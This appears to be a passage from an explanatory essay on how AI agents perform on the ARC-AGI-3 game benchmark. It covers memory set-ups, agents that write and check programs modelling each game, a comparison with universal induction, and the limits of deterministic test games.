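In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the other set-up preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had found a similar effect with an earlier model. What an agent keeps from its history can evidently matter as much here as it did for context trees and state maps.

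ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares an earlier Astra model with about 500 members of the public. With its own memory functions, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. When it could also run code, it wrote programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a navigation program, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what it saw.

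This is closer to universal induction than anything the robots do. The hypotheses are programs. The model rejects or repairs those that contradict the history, then uses the surviving program to search for a plan. Unlike universal induction, it keeps only one or a few programs at a time, and its preference among programs comes from training rather than program length. When only one program survives, the model also has no weights over programs to calculate the value of an experiment.

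High scores may partly reflect familiarity with the type of game. Claude Opus 5, the leader in July, improved much less over its predecessor on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. It did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way.

ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike the real world. The games also pause until the player acts, and their rules stay the same long enough for one correct program to suffice. A harder test for an agent in a changing world would change a rule partway through a game without warning, then compare the model with a copy that kept using its old program.
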